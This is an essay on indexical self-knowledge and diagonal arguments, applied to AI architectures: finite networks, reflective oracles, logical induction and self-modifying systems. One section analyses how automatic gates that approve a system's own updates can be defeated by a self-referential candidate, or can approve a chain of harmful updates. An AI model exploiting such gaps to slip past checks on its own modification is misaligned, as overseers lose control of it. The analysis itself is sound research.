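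The middle three show why the theorem needs careful wording. "I am in a room" is indexical because in other models it is true of one speaker and false of another, yet it follows from "everyone is in a room". Similarly, "if I am Clara, I am in room 1" follows from "Clara is in room 1". The exception covers both inferences. "I am here now" is true in every model, so by Russell's definition it is not indexical, even though it contains three indexical words.

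The exception covers every valid argument of this kind. If impersonal premises entail a conclusion, the conclusion is true in all context-shifts of their models, because the premises are true there too. The theorem therefore means that I can infer from an impersonal description only those things about myself that any other reader could infer about themselves.

Stated like this, the point may sound trivial, and names behave in much the same way. A report that never mentions Smith entails that Smith is over forty only if it entails that everyone is. But adding a sentence about Smith leaves the report impersonal, whereas adding "I am Clara" makes it true for Clara and false for Dora.

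### The theorem and the diagonal

The barrier theorem is as much a result of logic as Lawvere's, but its proof uses no self-application and no flip. It needs only one sentence whose truth value changes with the speaker. The proof also doesn't depend on a complete table, or show that one is impossible. Even if we give the women every impersonal truth, the conclusion still doesn't follow. The same proof works for "here", where nobody has to represent herself, and Russell adapts it to show that sentences about the past and present don't entail sentences about the future, again with exceptions.

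The four questions about what is missing also have different answers for the two results. In Clara's case, the missing item is a true sentence, "I am Clara", whereas the flipped diagonal is a pattern that may be false of everything in its table. No impersonal description, however long, includes Clara's sentence, though Clara may still know it. The flipped diagonal is missing only from the rows of its own table.

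One indexical premise, "I am Clara", would help Clara where more memory or more impersonal information would not. Once she knows it, she can replace "I" with "Clara" in any sentence and look up the answer. This leaves no new gap, whereas when we added the missing row 101 to the table with three items, the larger table had missing rows of its own. A receptionist who knows both women can also tell her "you are Clara", but can't do this by adding a page to the impersonal record, because Dora would read the same page.

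The first-person premise has to be true of only one subject. A god who learns "I throw manna" can work out which god he is, because only one god throws manna. Clara can't work out who she is from "I see a white wall", because Dora sees one too.

Time may require a separate premise. Russell's shifts keep the time fixed, because otherwise "it is raining in Paris" would count as indexical. Someone who allows only dated sentences in an impersonal description will also need a premise giving the current time. Lewis imagines an insomniac who knows that he lies awake on the night of 13–14 February 1978 but wonders what time it is. If somebody tells him that it is 3:49, he will soon need to be told again because the time will have changed.

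The indexical gap requires at least two candidates for being me, but the diagonal arguments apply even if there is only one. The difference is clearest if Clara is the only individual in the world. "Everyone is Clara" then entails "I am Clara", so she has nothing left to learn about who she is. But the knower paradox still applies to her, and she still can't correctly answer yes or no to the question "Is your answer to this question no?"

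### Grim's arguments against omniscience

The American philosopher Patrick Grim has used both kinds of argument against omniscience. In *Problems with Omniscience*, he defines an omniscient being as one that knows all truths and believes no falsehoods, and gives several reasons why there can't be one.

Grim considers sentence (1), "X does not believe that (1) is true", where X is any candidate for omniscience. If (1) is true, X fails to believe a truth, and if it is false, X believes a falsehood. He also uses the knower paradox, applying the principles about Ada's knowledge to God.

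Another of Grim's arguments relies on Cantor's theorem. Suppose there were a set T of all truths. For each subset of T there is a different truth, for example about whether that subset contains a particular truth t₁. But T has more subsets than members, so it can't contain all of these truths.

Grim then presents the argument from indexicals as a separate difficulty. He borrows Perry's story and makes himself the shopper. When he realises that he is making a mess, he learns something he can express only as "I am making a mess". Anyone else can know at most that Grim is making a mess, or that *he* is. So Grim knows something no other being can know, and since Grim isn't omniscient, nobody is.

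Russell proves that "I am making a mess" doesn't follow from impersonal truths. Grim makes the stronger claim that what he knows when he knows "I am making a mess" is a separate truth, which nobody else can know. Someone could resist this claim by accepting Perry's view that other people can believe the same thing about Grim, though not in the first-person way.

Perry's view doesn't resolve sentence (1), however, which refers to itself by a number and contains no "I". We can block the paradoxical sentences and the Cantorian argument by dividing truth into levels, as Tarski did. Grim replies that this concedes his conclusion, because nobody could then know the truths of all levels together. But dividing truth into levels doesn't affect "I am making a mess", which doesn't mention truth or knowledge. Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, rejects the Cantorian argument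 as self-referentially incoherent, and that objection doesn't apply to the shopper example. The two kinds of argument can therefore succeed or fail independently.

(Omniscience could also survive in name only. Grim reports that Nagasawa, in *Divine omniscience and knowledge de se*, requires an omniscient being to know only what a being of its kind can know. Grim replies that a stone would then be omniscient, because it knows everything that a stone can know.)

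### Doubts about the essential indexical

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicals have any special role in thought or action. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they call the entire topic "an illusion". De Ponte quotes that passage in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* to defend Perry against it. Ofra Magidor is another prominent sceptic. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he originally meant.

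The sceptics have a good point about Perry's supermarket. Suppose a tenant wants to complain to her landlord but doesn't know that he is the man she passes on the stairs every morning. When she finds out, she stops him and complains. Her discovery that the man on the stairs is her landlord explains why she does this. If we replace "her landlord" with "the man on the stairs", the explanation fails, even though both descriptions refer to the same man. So an explanation of an action can depend on how it describes someone, even when "I" isn't involved.

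But the impersonal record could remove the tenant's ignorance by including the sentence "the landlord is the man who uses the stairs at eight". Lewis's two gods already know every such sentence to be true. Perry's story by itself may therefore show only that people can fail to recognise somebody, but Lewis's story shows more, as long as we agree that each god could still not know which of the two he is.

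Dilip Ninan separates two questions that people in this debate can conflate, whether first-person thoughts are needed for action and whether they cause special trouble for theories of belief. Someone could deny that they are needed for action and still think that theories of belief must account for them.

Some systems seem able to act without an "I". For example, four lifts in a building could each have their own controller, with all four controllers receiving the same messages. When the message "the door of lift 3 is blocked" arrives, the controller in lift 3 reopens its door because an engineer has wired it to respond to the number 3. No part of the system has a word for "I" or needs to work out that it is lift 3. But if the engineer moves that controller to lift 4 without changing the wiring, it will respond to the wrong messages. Something has to connect the number in the message to this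 particular door, but that connection can be made by wiring rather than by a thought.

Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, argues that if thinking is computation over inner representations, there are no indexical thoughts. If so, what distinguishes me from others in my own thinking might be more like the wire than a word. Moore makes a related claim about a woman who knows that a table is immediately to her left and can put a cup on it. He holds that nothing she could say would adequately express the connection she perceives between where the table is and what she can do. An engineer could describe this connection in detail, but the description would not make her arm move.

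None of this affects Russell's theorem, which is about sentences. Whether thought has a corresponding gap depends on whether a thinker has anything that works like a sentence containing "I".

### Whether the gods lack a fact

What does a god learn when he finds out which god he is? Perry considers the view that he learns a truth only he can grasp. Perry admits that he has no knockdown argument against such truths, but they fit best with a universe that contains countless private perspectives besides the world we share, and he believes only in the shared world. He therefore separates *what* someone believes from the *state* in which she believes it. Anybody can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, and anybody can be in the state that leads people to say "I am making a mess". But only Perry can have *that* belief by being in *that* state, a form of limited access he calls "metaphysically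 benign".

Grim objects that when the shopper realises he is the one making the mess, he gains new information as well as a new way of knowing it, and he may be ashamed of what he has learned.

Lewis can accept most of this without positing anything extra in the world. On his account, the god does learn something, and could have been wrong about it, but he doesn't discover a further way the world is. Grim and Lewis disagree partly about how to use the word "fact". The god was missing a fact if a fact is anything somebody can find out, but not if a fact must distinguish one possible world from another.

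The god can say "I" and knows that he means himself by it. He can also refer to the same god as "the one on the tallest mountain". But he doesn't know that the two expressions refer to the same god, so it would also be misleading to say that he only lacks a way of referring to himself.

This gap does not explain why people fail to perceive a self when they look inward, because not knowing who one is and not perceiving a self can each occur without the other. In Perry's mirrors, the shopper sees himself clearly but doesn't know that it is him. Now suppose a messenger tells the god on the tallest mountain which god he is. This closes the gap, but if he looks inward he will presumably still find thoughts about manna and no thinker.

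Russell's method of proof shows why Hume could not have learned from his imaginary hum that he was the angry one. If we keep the hum and its source the same but change the speaker, "the thing making that hum is angry" stays true, while "I am angry" may become false. The same would be true of any object Hume might have found. But Russell's method doesn't explain why he found no such object, and we still need an account of introspection such as Howell's for that.

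## Which AI architectures the arguments bind

Neither Russell's barrier theorem nor Howell's account of introspection mentions memory or running time. Most of the other results depend on one or the other, so they can hold for one machine and fail for another. We can sort possible AI systems into four broad classes:

- finite networks, whose memory has a fixed size;
- systems that run programs in memory that can grow without limit;
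- reasoners that answer with probabilities instead of yes or no;
- systems that rewrite their own programs.

The classes overlap. A language model with fixed weights, limited numerical precision and a limit on how much text it can read is a finite network. If it can also write to a disk that somebody enlarges whenever it fills up, it belongs with the systems that have unbounded memory.

### Finite machines

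The halting problem can be solved for finite machines. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no further input and has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. An outside computer can therefore determine whether the machine halts by running a copy of it for 2ⁿ steps, using n bits for the copy and about n more for a counter.

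The solution may be useless in practice. Even with only 100 bits, 2¹⁰⁰ steps at a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years. But the only obstacle is time, and a particular machine may allow a shortcut. By contrast, no program can solve an uncomputable problem in every case, however long it runs.

The machine has n bits and this method needs about 2n, so the machine cannot use it on itself or on another machine of the same size.

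Finite size does not rule out self-description either. Suppose a network receives a number i and should output its own i-th weight. If all its weights are zero, it always outputs zero, which is correct. The example is trivial, but anyone who argues that finite networks cannot describe themselves has to explain why it is not a counterexample.

The fixed depth of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, also limits what it can compute. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that one pass through a transformer can perform only computations in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. A model that generates text step by step is partly exempt from this limit, since each pass can use the output of earlier passes.

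### What it costs to simulate oneself

Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, argues that a machine limited to T steps cannot decide whether it will halt within T steps. To learn what happens at step T, the machine has to simulate T steps, and it needs at least one more to report the result.

The proof starts with an arbitrary machine, for which no shortcut is available, and then applies the conclusion to one particular machine, the one making the decision. But a particular machine may have a shortcut. For example, a program can print "I stop after this sentence" and then stop.

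A diagonal argument does establish the bound for general methods. Suppose a machine D can take the code of any machine A and decide whether A, running on its own code, halts within T steps. Let X be a machine that works exactly like D until D reaches its verdict, then runs forever if the verdict is yes and halts if it is no. Suppose also that D, given the code of X, reaches its verdict within T steps. If the verdict is yes, X never halts on its own code. If it is no, X halts within T steps. D is wrong either way, so it must need at least T + 1 steps for X.

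Sung then looks at what happens as the time limit grows. A record shows, for each step up to some point, whether the machine has halted by then, and an operator F adds one more entry. No finite record is a fixed point of F, because F always adds an entry, but the complete infinite record is one. Sung describes this as a transition from finite to infinite computation.

Yet we can compute any entry k in the infinite record by running the machine for k steps. If the machine halts at step 5, the whole record can be described in one line as five 0s (steps 0 to 4) followed by 1s forever. The halting problem, which here means deciding whether a machine's record contains a 1 anywhere, is uncomputable. A machine computing entries under a deadline may miss one that it would reach with slightly more time, but extra time does not give it a general method for solving the halting problem.

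Sung adds in a remark that fixed-depth circuits face the same overhead. This is wrong for halting, because a signal passes through the same number of layers every time, so the circuit always finishes. A wire that always carries "yes" is therefore enough for the circuit to output correctly whether it will finish.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The engineer's lamp did the opposite of whatever the machine predicted, so no yes/no prediction could be right. Probabilities change this.

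Suppose a system hears a forecast p, the probability that it will perform some action, and then performs it with probability r(p). As with the party guest, the forecast is correct if r(p) = p. Let

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

This system tends to do the opposite of what is forecast. If it receives a forecast that it will certainly act, it acts with probability 0.1, and if it receives a forecast that it certainly won't, it acts with probability 0.9. But if the forecast probability is 0.5, it acts with probability 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct.

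A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can find this value by trial and error. If she announces 0.9, the system acts with probability 0.18. If she announces 0.18 next, it acts with probability 0.756, and then come 0.295 and 0.664. Each value is on the other side of 0.5 from the one before, and its distance from 0.5 is 0.8 times as large. After 17 corrections she is within 0.01. (With r(p) = 1 − p, her forecasts would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 would still be correct.)

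If r is continuous, a correct forecast exists. The difference r(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where r(p) = p.

The argument fails if the system's response has a threshold. Suppose the system certainly acts if p is below 0.5 and certainly doesn't if p is 0.5 or more. Then r(p) − p drops from about 0.5 just below the threshold to −0.5 at the threshold, and it is never zero. This system therefore makes every probability prediction wrong, as well as every yes-or-no prediction.

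We can restore the correct forecast by having the system toss a fair coin when it hears exactly 0.5. A little noise has the same effect without this special rule. Suppose the system reads the forecast with an error that is equally likely to be anything between −0.01 and 0.01, and applies its usual threshold to what it reads. For a forecast p between 0.49 and 0.51, it acts with probability (0.51 − p)/0.02. This probability falls continuously from 1 to 0 and equals p at 0.5, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

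In Lawvere's terms, exchanging yes and no is a flip because it leaves neither value unchanged, but exchanging p and 1 − p is not, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged. No continuous function from [0, 1] to itself is a flip, but the threshold function, which is discontinuous, is a flip. The diagonal argument therefore still applies to a probabilistic reasoner if anything puts a sharp threshold on its exact probabilities.

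Computers also round their numbers. With r(p) = 0.85 − 0.8p, the correct forecast is 0.4722…, so a forecaster limited to two decimals announces 0.47. The system then acts with probability 0.474, so her forecast is slightly off, but no paradox arises.

The drawback of this escape is that a forecast of 0.5, though correct as a probability, doesn't specify what the system will do. If the system takes its "random" choices from a stored list, an engineer who reads the list can predict the action exactly, as long as she doesn't announce her prediction.

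### Reflective oracles

The same idea works for many machines at once, even if they reason about one another and themselves. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions on request, even if no program could work out the answers.

A machine asks the oracle, "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may toss coins and may consult the oracle too, even about M. For machines that always output 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

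- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no;
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would always return yes and M would always output 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always return no and M would always output 1. So the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle returns yes half the time. A generalised form of the continuity argument proves that one oracle can satisfy all such conditions together.

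But no program can compute the oracle's probabilities for every machine, even roughly. Suppose a program could compute them to within 0.1. A machine Z could then run this program on the question "Does Z output 1 with probability greater than 0.5?" and output 0 if the computed probability of a yes is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. If Z outputs 0, the oracle is certain to answer no, but the program gave a yes a probability above 0.5. If Z outputs 1, the oracle is certain to answer yes, but the program gave a yes a probability of 0.5 or less. In both cases the program is off by at least 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate to within 0.1.

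The oracle works because machines can only sample its answers. Z instead computes the odds and applies a threshold, which brings the flip back. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approach a reflective oracle by revising its estimates forever, though it can never confirm that an estimate is final. A computer can find suitable odds for a finite collection of machines with time limits, but this may take a long time. Reflective oracles therefore prove that consistent self-prediction is possible in principle, even among machines built to defeat it, but they are not designs for a working system.

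### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a computable reasoner. Each day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, while a separate process slowly proves more theorems.

"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. A sentence with probability 0.7 costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper constructs one by finding prices each day at which the traders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader's purchases must vary continuously with the prices, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to not buying at a threshold price.

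Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that a logical inductor assigns to φ on day n. "Logical Induction" proves that the inductor learns what its own probabilities are. Suppose an efficient program lists one sentence φₙ for each day, and let a and b be the ends of an interval. If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by some margin, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 to the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b". If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside by that margin, it assigns a probability close to 0. As n grows, the margin can shrink to zero and the errors disappear.

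The sentence χₙ, which amounts to "today's probability of this sentence is less than 0.8", shows why a margin is needed. At a price of 0.7 the sentence would be true, so traders would buy it and push the price up. At 0.9 it would be false, so they would sell. The price provably approaches 0.8 as n grows.

On any given day χₙ is either true or false, since its price is either below 0.8 or not. Anyone with enough time can calculate the price, and the reasoner will eventually learn the answer too, because the process that proves theorems will settle χₙ. But on the day itself, the reasoner doesn't know whether its own belief is below 0.8. This comes closer to elusiveness than the missing rows did, because the reasoner lacks a fact about itself, though the fact is very small and the lack is temporary.

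Gödel's limit remains in a weaker form. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the reasoner becomes almost certain as n increases that no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from its axioms. But the probability it gives to the axioms being consistent, meaning that no proof of any length derives a contradiction, stays below 1 even in the limit.

These theorems describe what happens eventually, without a useful bound on when, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on realistic problems.

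### Systems that rewrite themselves

Self-modifying programs can compute only what fixed programs can, because a fixed interpreter can run them by treating their text as data. A self-modifying system with bounded memory is also still a finite machine. The interesting question is what a self-modifying system can establish about its next version.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study an automatic gate that approves or rejects proposed updates. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can approve every improvement and reject everything else.

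The proof constructs a candidate, q, that the gate misjudges. By Kleene's recursion theorem, q can obtain its own text, so it can run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate approves, q outputs 0, so it is not an improvement. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so it would have been an improvement. The problem remains even if the gate only has to find one good candidate rather than judge them all, because the proposer can offer a list containing only q and copies of p.

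A gate that tosses coins also fails, even if it only has to be right with probability 2/3. Randomness solved the problem for the forecaster, but this gate cannot settle at 0.5 because it must favour the right answer. A program can run the gate on every possible sequence of coin tosses, calculate the exact probabilities of its answers, and apply a threshold to them, as Z did.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result about gates is close to Rice's theorem. Like Rice's theorem, it isn't specific to a system's own case, since q could defeat another system's gate in the same way.

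The limit disappears if a program's score counts only what it outputs within T steps and the list of proposals is finite. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and compare the results. The time needed for simulation, which limits what a machine can find out about itself, helps here because a candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself can't finish within T steps. The gate takes longer than that to run.

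But a gate that is always right about the bounded score can still approve a series of harmful updates. For example, a program might start out solving all six of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 6. Each new version then solves one more task quickly but stops solving another altogether.

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
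|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate approves every update, and none of the programs refers to itself. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Moser and colleagues also exempt gates that consult a human, arguing that such a gate is not a computable procedure. But if some program could reproduce the human's verdicts, q could contain that program, and the exemption would not hold.

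Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that self-modification always requires something that the operation leaves unchanged. Von Neumann's machine, for example, copies its description without rewriting it. Perrier represents a system's update, the labels that distinguish its parts, and its self-representation as operators. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. If the update does not commute with the labels, it also does not commute with a self-representation built from them, unless the differences cancel.

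A coarse self-representation can still hold after the system changes. Suppose a system has two parts, labelled 1 and 2, and an update exchanges them. If the self-representation multiplies each part by the square of its label, it uses the numbers 1 and 4, so the result depends on whether the system updates or represents itself first. If it uses (label − 1.5)² instead, it multiplies both parts by 0.25, and the order makes no difference.

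The requirement also applies to only one operation at a time. A program can write a new editor and hand control to it, and the new editor can then overwrite the old one. No part has to stay the same through both steps, except perhaps the processor that carries them out. Perrier is mainly worried about whether the result is still the same system. That is a serious question, but a system may keep its identity without perceiving itself, or perceive itself at one moment and be replaced at the next.

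### The formal results by architecture

In this table, "holds" means that the limit named on the left applies to systems of that class.

| Result | Finite network | Unbounded memory | Probabilistic reasoner | Self-modifying system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every table of self-entries lacks a row (Lawvere) | Holds for yes/no entries: n bits give 2ⁿ rows but 2^(2ⁿ) patterns. | Holds if every program must answer. Fails if programs may run forever, since a universal program has a row for each. | Holds if sharp thresholds count as functions. Continuous functions include no flip. | Holds for each version that has a flip: a new row also brings a new column. |
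| An observer cannot distinguish all states of the whole (Breuer) | Holds if the surroundings can vary while the observer's state stays the same. | Holds on the same condition: added memory enlarges the whole too. | Holds on the same condition: it can only spread its probabilities over the states it confuses. | Holds on the same condition: rewriting changes which states it confuses. |
| No answer is right if the outcome reverses it (Wolpert, the lamp) | Holds: an output bit cannot equal its opposite. | Holds for every answer, though a program can avoid error by never answering. | Fails if the response is continuous. Holds for a sharp threshold. | Holds for each answer, though a later version can report the earlier answer correctly. |
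| No general method predicts T steps in fewer than T + 1 | No uniform limit for one fixed size: a larger computer can store all the answers in advance. | Holds for methods that cover every program. Particular programs may have shortcuts. | Holds for exact deterministic answers. The proof does not cover estimates. | Holds when a version must judge every possible successor. A known successor may have a shortcut. |
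| No program decides behaviour in general (Turing, Rice, the gate) | Fails: a larger computer can run through all the states. | Holds: there is no last state to check. | Holds even if the answer only has to be right with probability 2/3, when the programs it judges are unbounded. | Holds for unbounded successors. Fails with fixed time limits and finitely many proposals. |
| No consistent system proves its own consistency (Gödel) | Does not apply directly: the network can carry out only finitely many different proofs. | Holds if a program lists its axioms and they include enough arithmetic. | Holds for proof. A logical inductor can be confident but not certain. | Holds for each version: a new axiom gives a new system with its own unprovable sentence. |

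The table omits complete self-description because it is not a limit. By Kleene's theorem, any system that can run arbitrary programs can describe itself completely. This holds even if the system uses coin tosses or modifies itself, though a self-modifying system has to produce a new description after each edit. Whether a finite network can describe itself completely depends on its design, and the simplest network that can is the one whose weights are all zero.

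### Claims about every AI

Reflexive Reality applies Spivack's theorem to neural networks, formal theories, minds and organisations, and concludes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, can never be complete. We can test this on a network with a single switch. It has two states, on and off, and each stores a correct answer to the question "Which states count as on?" In a table with a row for each state's answer and a column for each state it describes, both rows read "yes" for on and "no" for off. The diagonal is therefore "yes, no", and flipping it gives "no" for on and "yes" for off. Neither state stores that answer, as the theorem requires, but the answer is false, so a researcher who has both states and their correct descriptions understands this switch completely.

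The theorem places no condition on what the entries mean, so it covers every architecture but cannot identify anything a researcher would need to know. The post also recommends that engineers certify large systems piece by piece, which may be good advice, but because of the systems' size rather than the theorem.

In the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) claims that no finite system of rules, and therefore no AI, can derive its own limits unless someone tells it about them. Buono argues that a system that proved facts about itself would have to contain a representation of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. A two-line program that prints its own text is a counterexample. A program that lists every proof from the axioms of arithmetic is another, because it will eventually print the formalised second incompleteness theorem, which is about the limits of those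 same axioms, without anyone supplying it as input.

Buono also offers a "minimal route" to the result, which starts from the fact that a finite list of rules cannot apply to every term. One of his examples elsewhere in the draft is a system with two rules for addition, where s(x) is the number after x:

0 + x → x

s(x) + y → s(x + y)

Both left-hand sides are sums, so neither rule applies to s(s(0)), the number 2. This term is the finished answer to 1 + 1 and leaves nothing to calculate, which is why no rule applies, yet terms like it are supposed to be the system's blind spots.

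He argues that a system cannot derive the existence of such terms, because its rules rewrite terms and don't inspect the list of rules. That is true of the two addition rules alone. But his theorem is about systems that can encode their own rules, and these systems can treat the list of rules as data. A program can collect the main symbol of each rule's left-hand side, which is "+" both times, compare it with the symbols 0, s and +, and report that no rule applies to 0.

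That leaves Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Buono concedes that practical language models probably don't meet the conditions for it. The system he constructs from a language model fails because it has only finitely many terms, none longer than the model's text limit, whereas the diagonal lemma turns a formula into a longer sentence. He then joins the model to a proof checker. A checker for a strong enough logic does have an unprovable sentence, but that sentence is the same whether a language model or a student writes the proofs.

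Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat self-reference as an ability that an AI needs before it can keep improving itself. Kleene's theorem implies that there is a program that simulates its own text for T steps. They call this introspection and conjecture that sustained self-modification requires an architecture built around it, with a working part, a description of that part, and an interpreter that can read the description. They note that Kleene's theorem does not show that current language models contain anything of this kind.

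A program that only simulates itself would learn very little. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, and the program also needs time to set up the simulation. The T steps it simulates are therefore its own first steps, in which it sets up the simulation and begins to run it. To learn something useful, it would have to simulate the part of itself that solves problems.

They prove part of the conjecture, namely that the architecture is necessary for a system that receives no outside copy of its source, computes its own edits, and can write any content into any region of its text while leaving the rest alone. They consider the edit that changes nothing. Its result is the complete source, so they conclude that the system must be able to produce that source. But a program in a computer's memory can leave a region unchanged by not writing to it, so a short program that can overwrite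 any memory cell, including its own, needs no description of itself.

Read literally, the definition also excludes every system. It requires a system to keep the same ability after any edit it makes to itself, but a system that replaces its whole text with a program that prints "hello" and stops loses that ability.

Some improvement also works without any self-description. Suppose a search program makes random changes to its current solution, doubling the step size after a success and halving it after a failure. It improves both its solution and the way it searches, but has no description of its own code. Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that this is improvement within a fixed framework, but that reply limits the conjecture to systems that have complete control over their own text.

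### Viewpoints, directed states and the word "I"

The perspectival accounts are not in the table because memory and running time make no difference to them. Other features of a design do.

The geometrical account applies only to systems that view things from a position in space. A single camera doesn't appear in its own view, just as the eye doesn't, but a program that only processes text has no position in the space the text describes.

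Howell's account requires states directed at something, and philosophers disagree about which machines have any. Suppose a delivery robot's map of the streets counts as such a state. The map shows streets and parcels but not the processor that maintains it, so the robot is in the position of Howell's perceiver. An engineer could change this by tagging every entry "estimate by processor 7", so that the robot cannot read an entry without its tag. The tag would do for the robot what the mark did for the woman who recognised her self-model as a model, and Howell could again object that it is only another hum.

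Shoemaker's argument applies here too, because the robot can learn something about itself from the tag only if it already treats processor 7 as itself. The argument applies to any system that tries to pick itself out by a feature, even if the system has no directed states or language. But the connection the system needs in advance can be a wire, as in the lifts.

The indexical gap depends on whether a system has to answer which system it is. Suppose a company runs the same deterministic program on two computers, A and B, with identical memory contents and inputs. Each copy has the complete text of the program and a full description of both computers. If someone asks both copies "Are you on A?", they give the same answer, because their states and inputs are the same. If that answer is yes or no, one of them is wrong.

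As with Clara, more memory would not help. Tossing a coin would not help either, since each copy would be right only half the time. Each could reasonably answer "with probability 0.5", but it would know no more about where it is. Both copies can answer correctly if they can read their own computers' serial numbers and the description lists those numbers.

A program that only sorts the list it receives doesn't need to know which copy it is. Both copies return the right list, and neither needs a symbol or wiring to represent itself.
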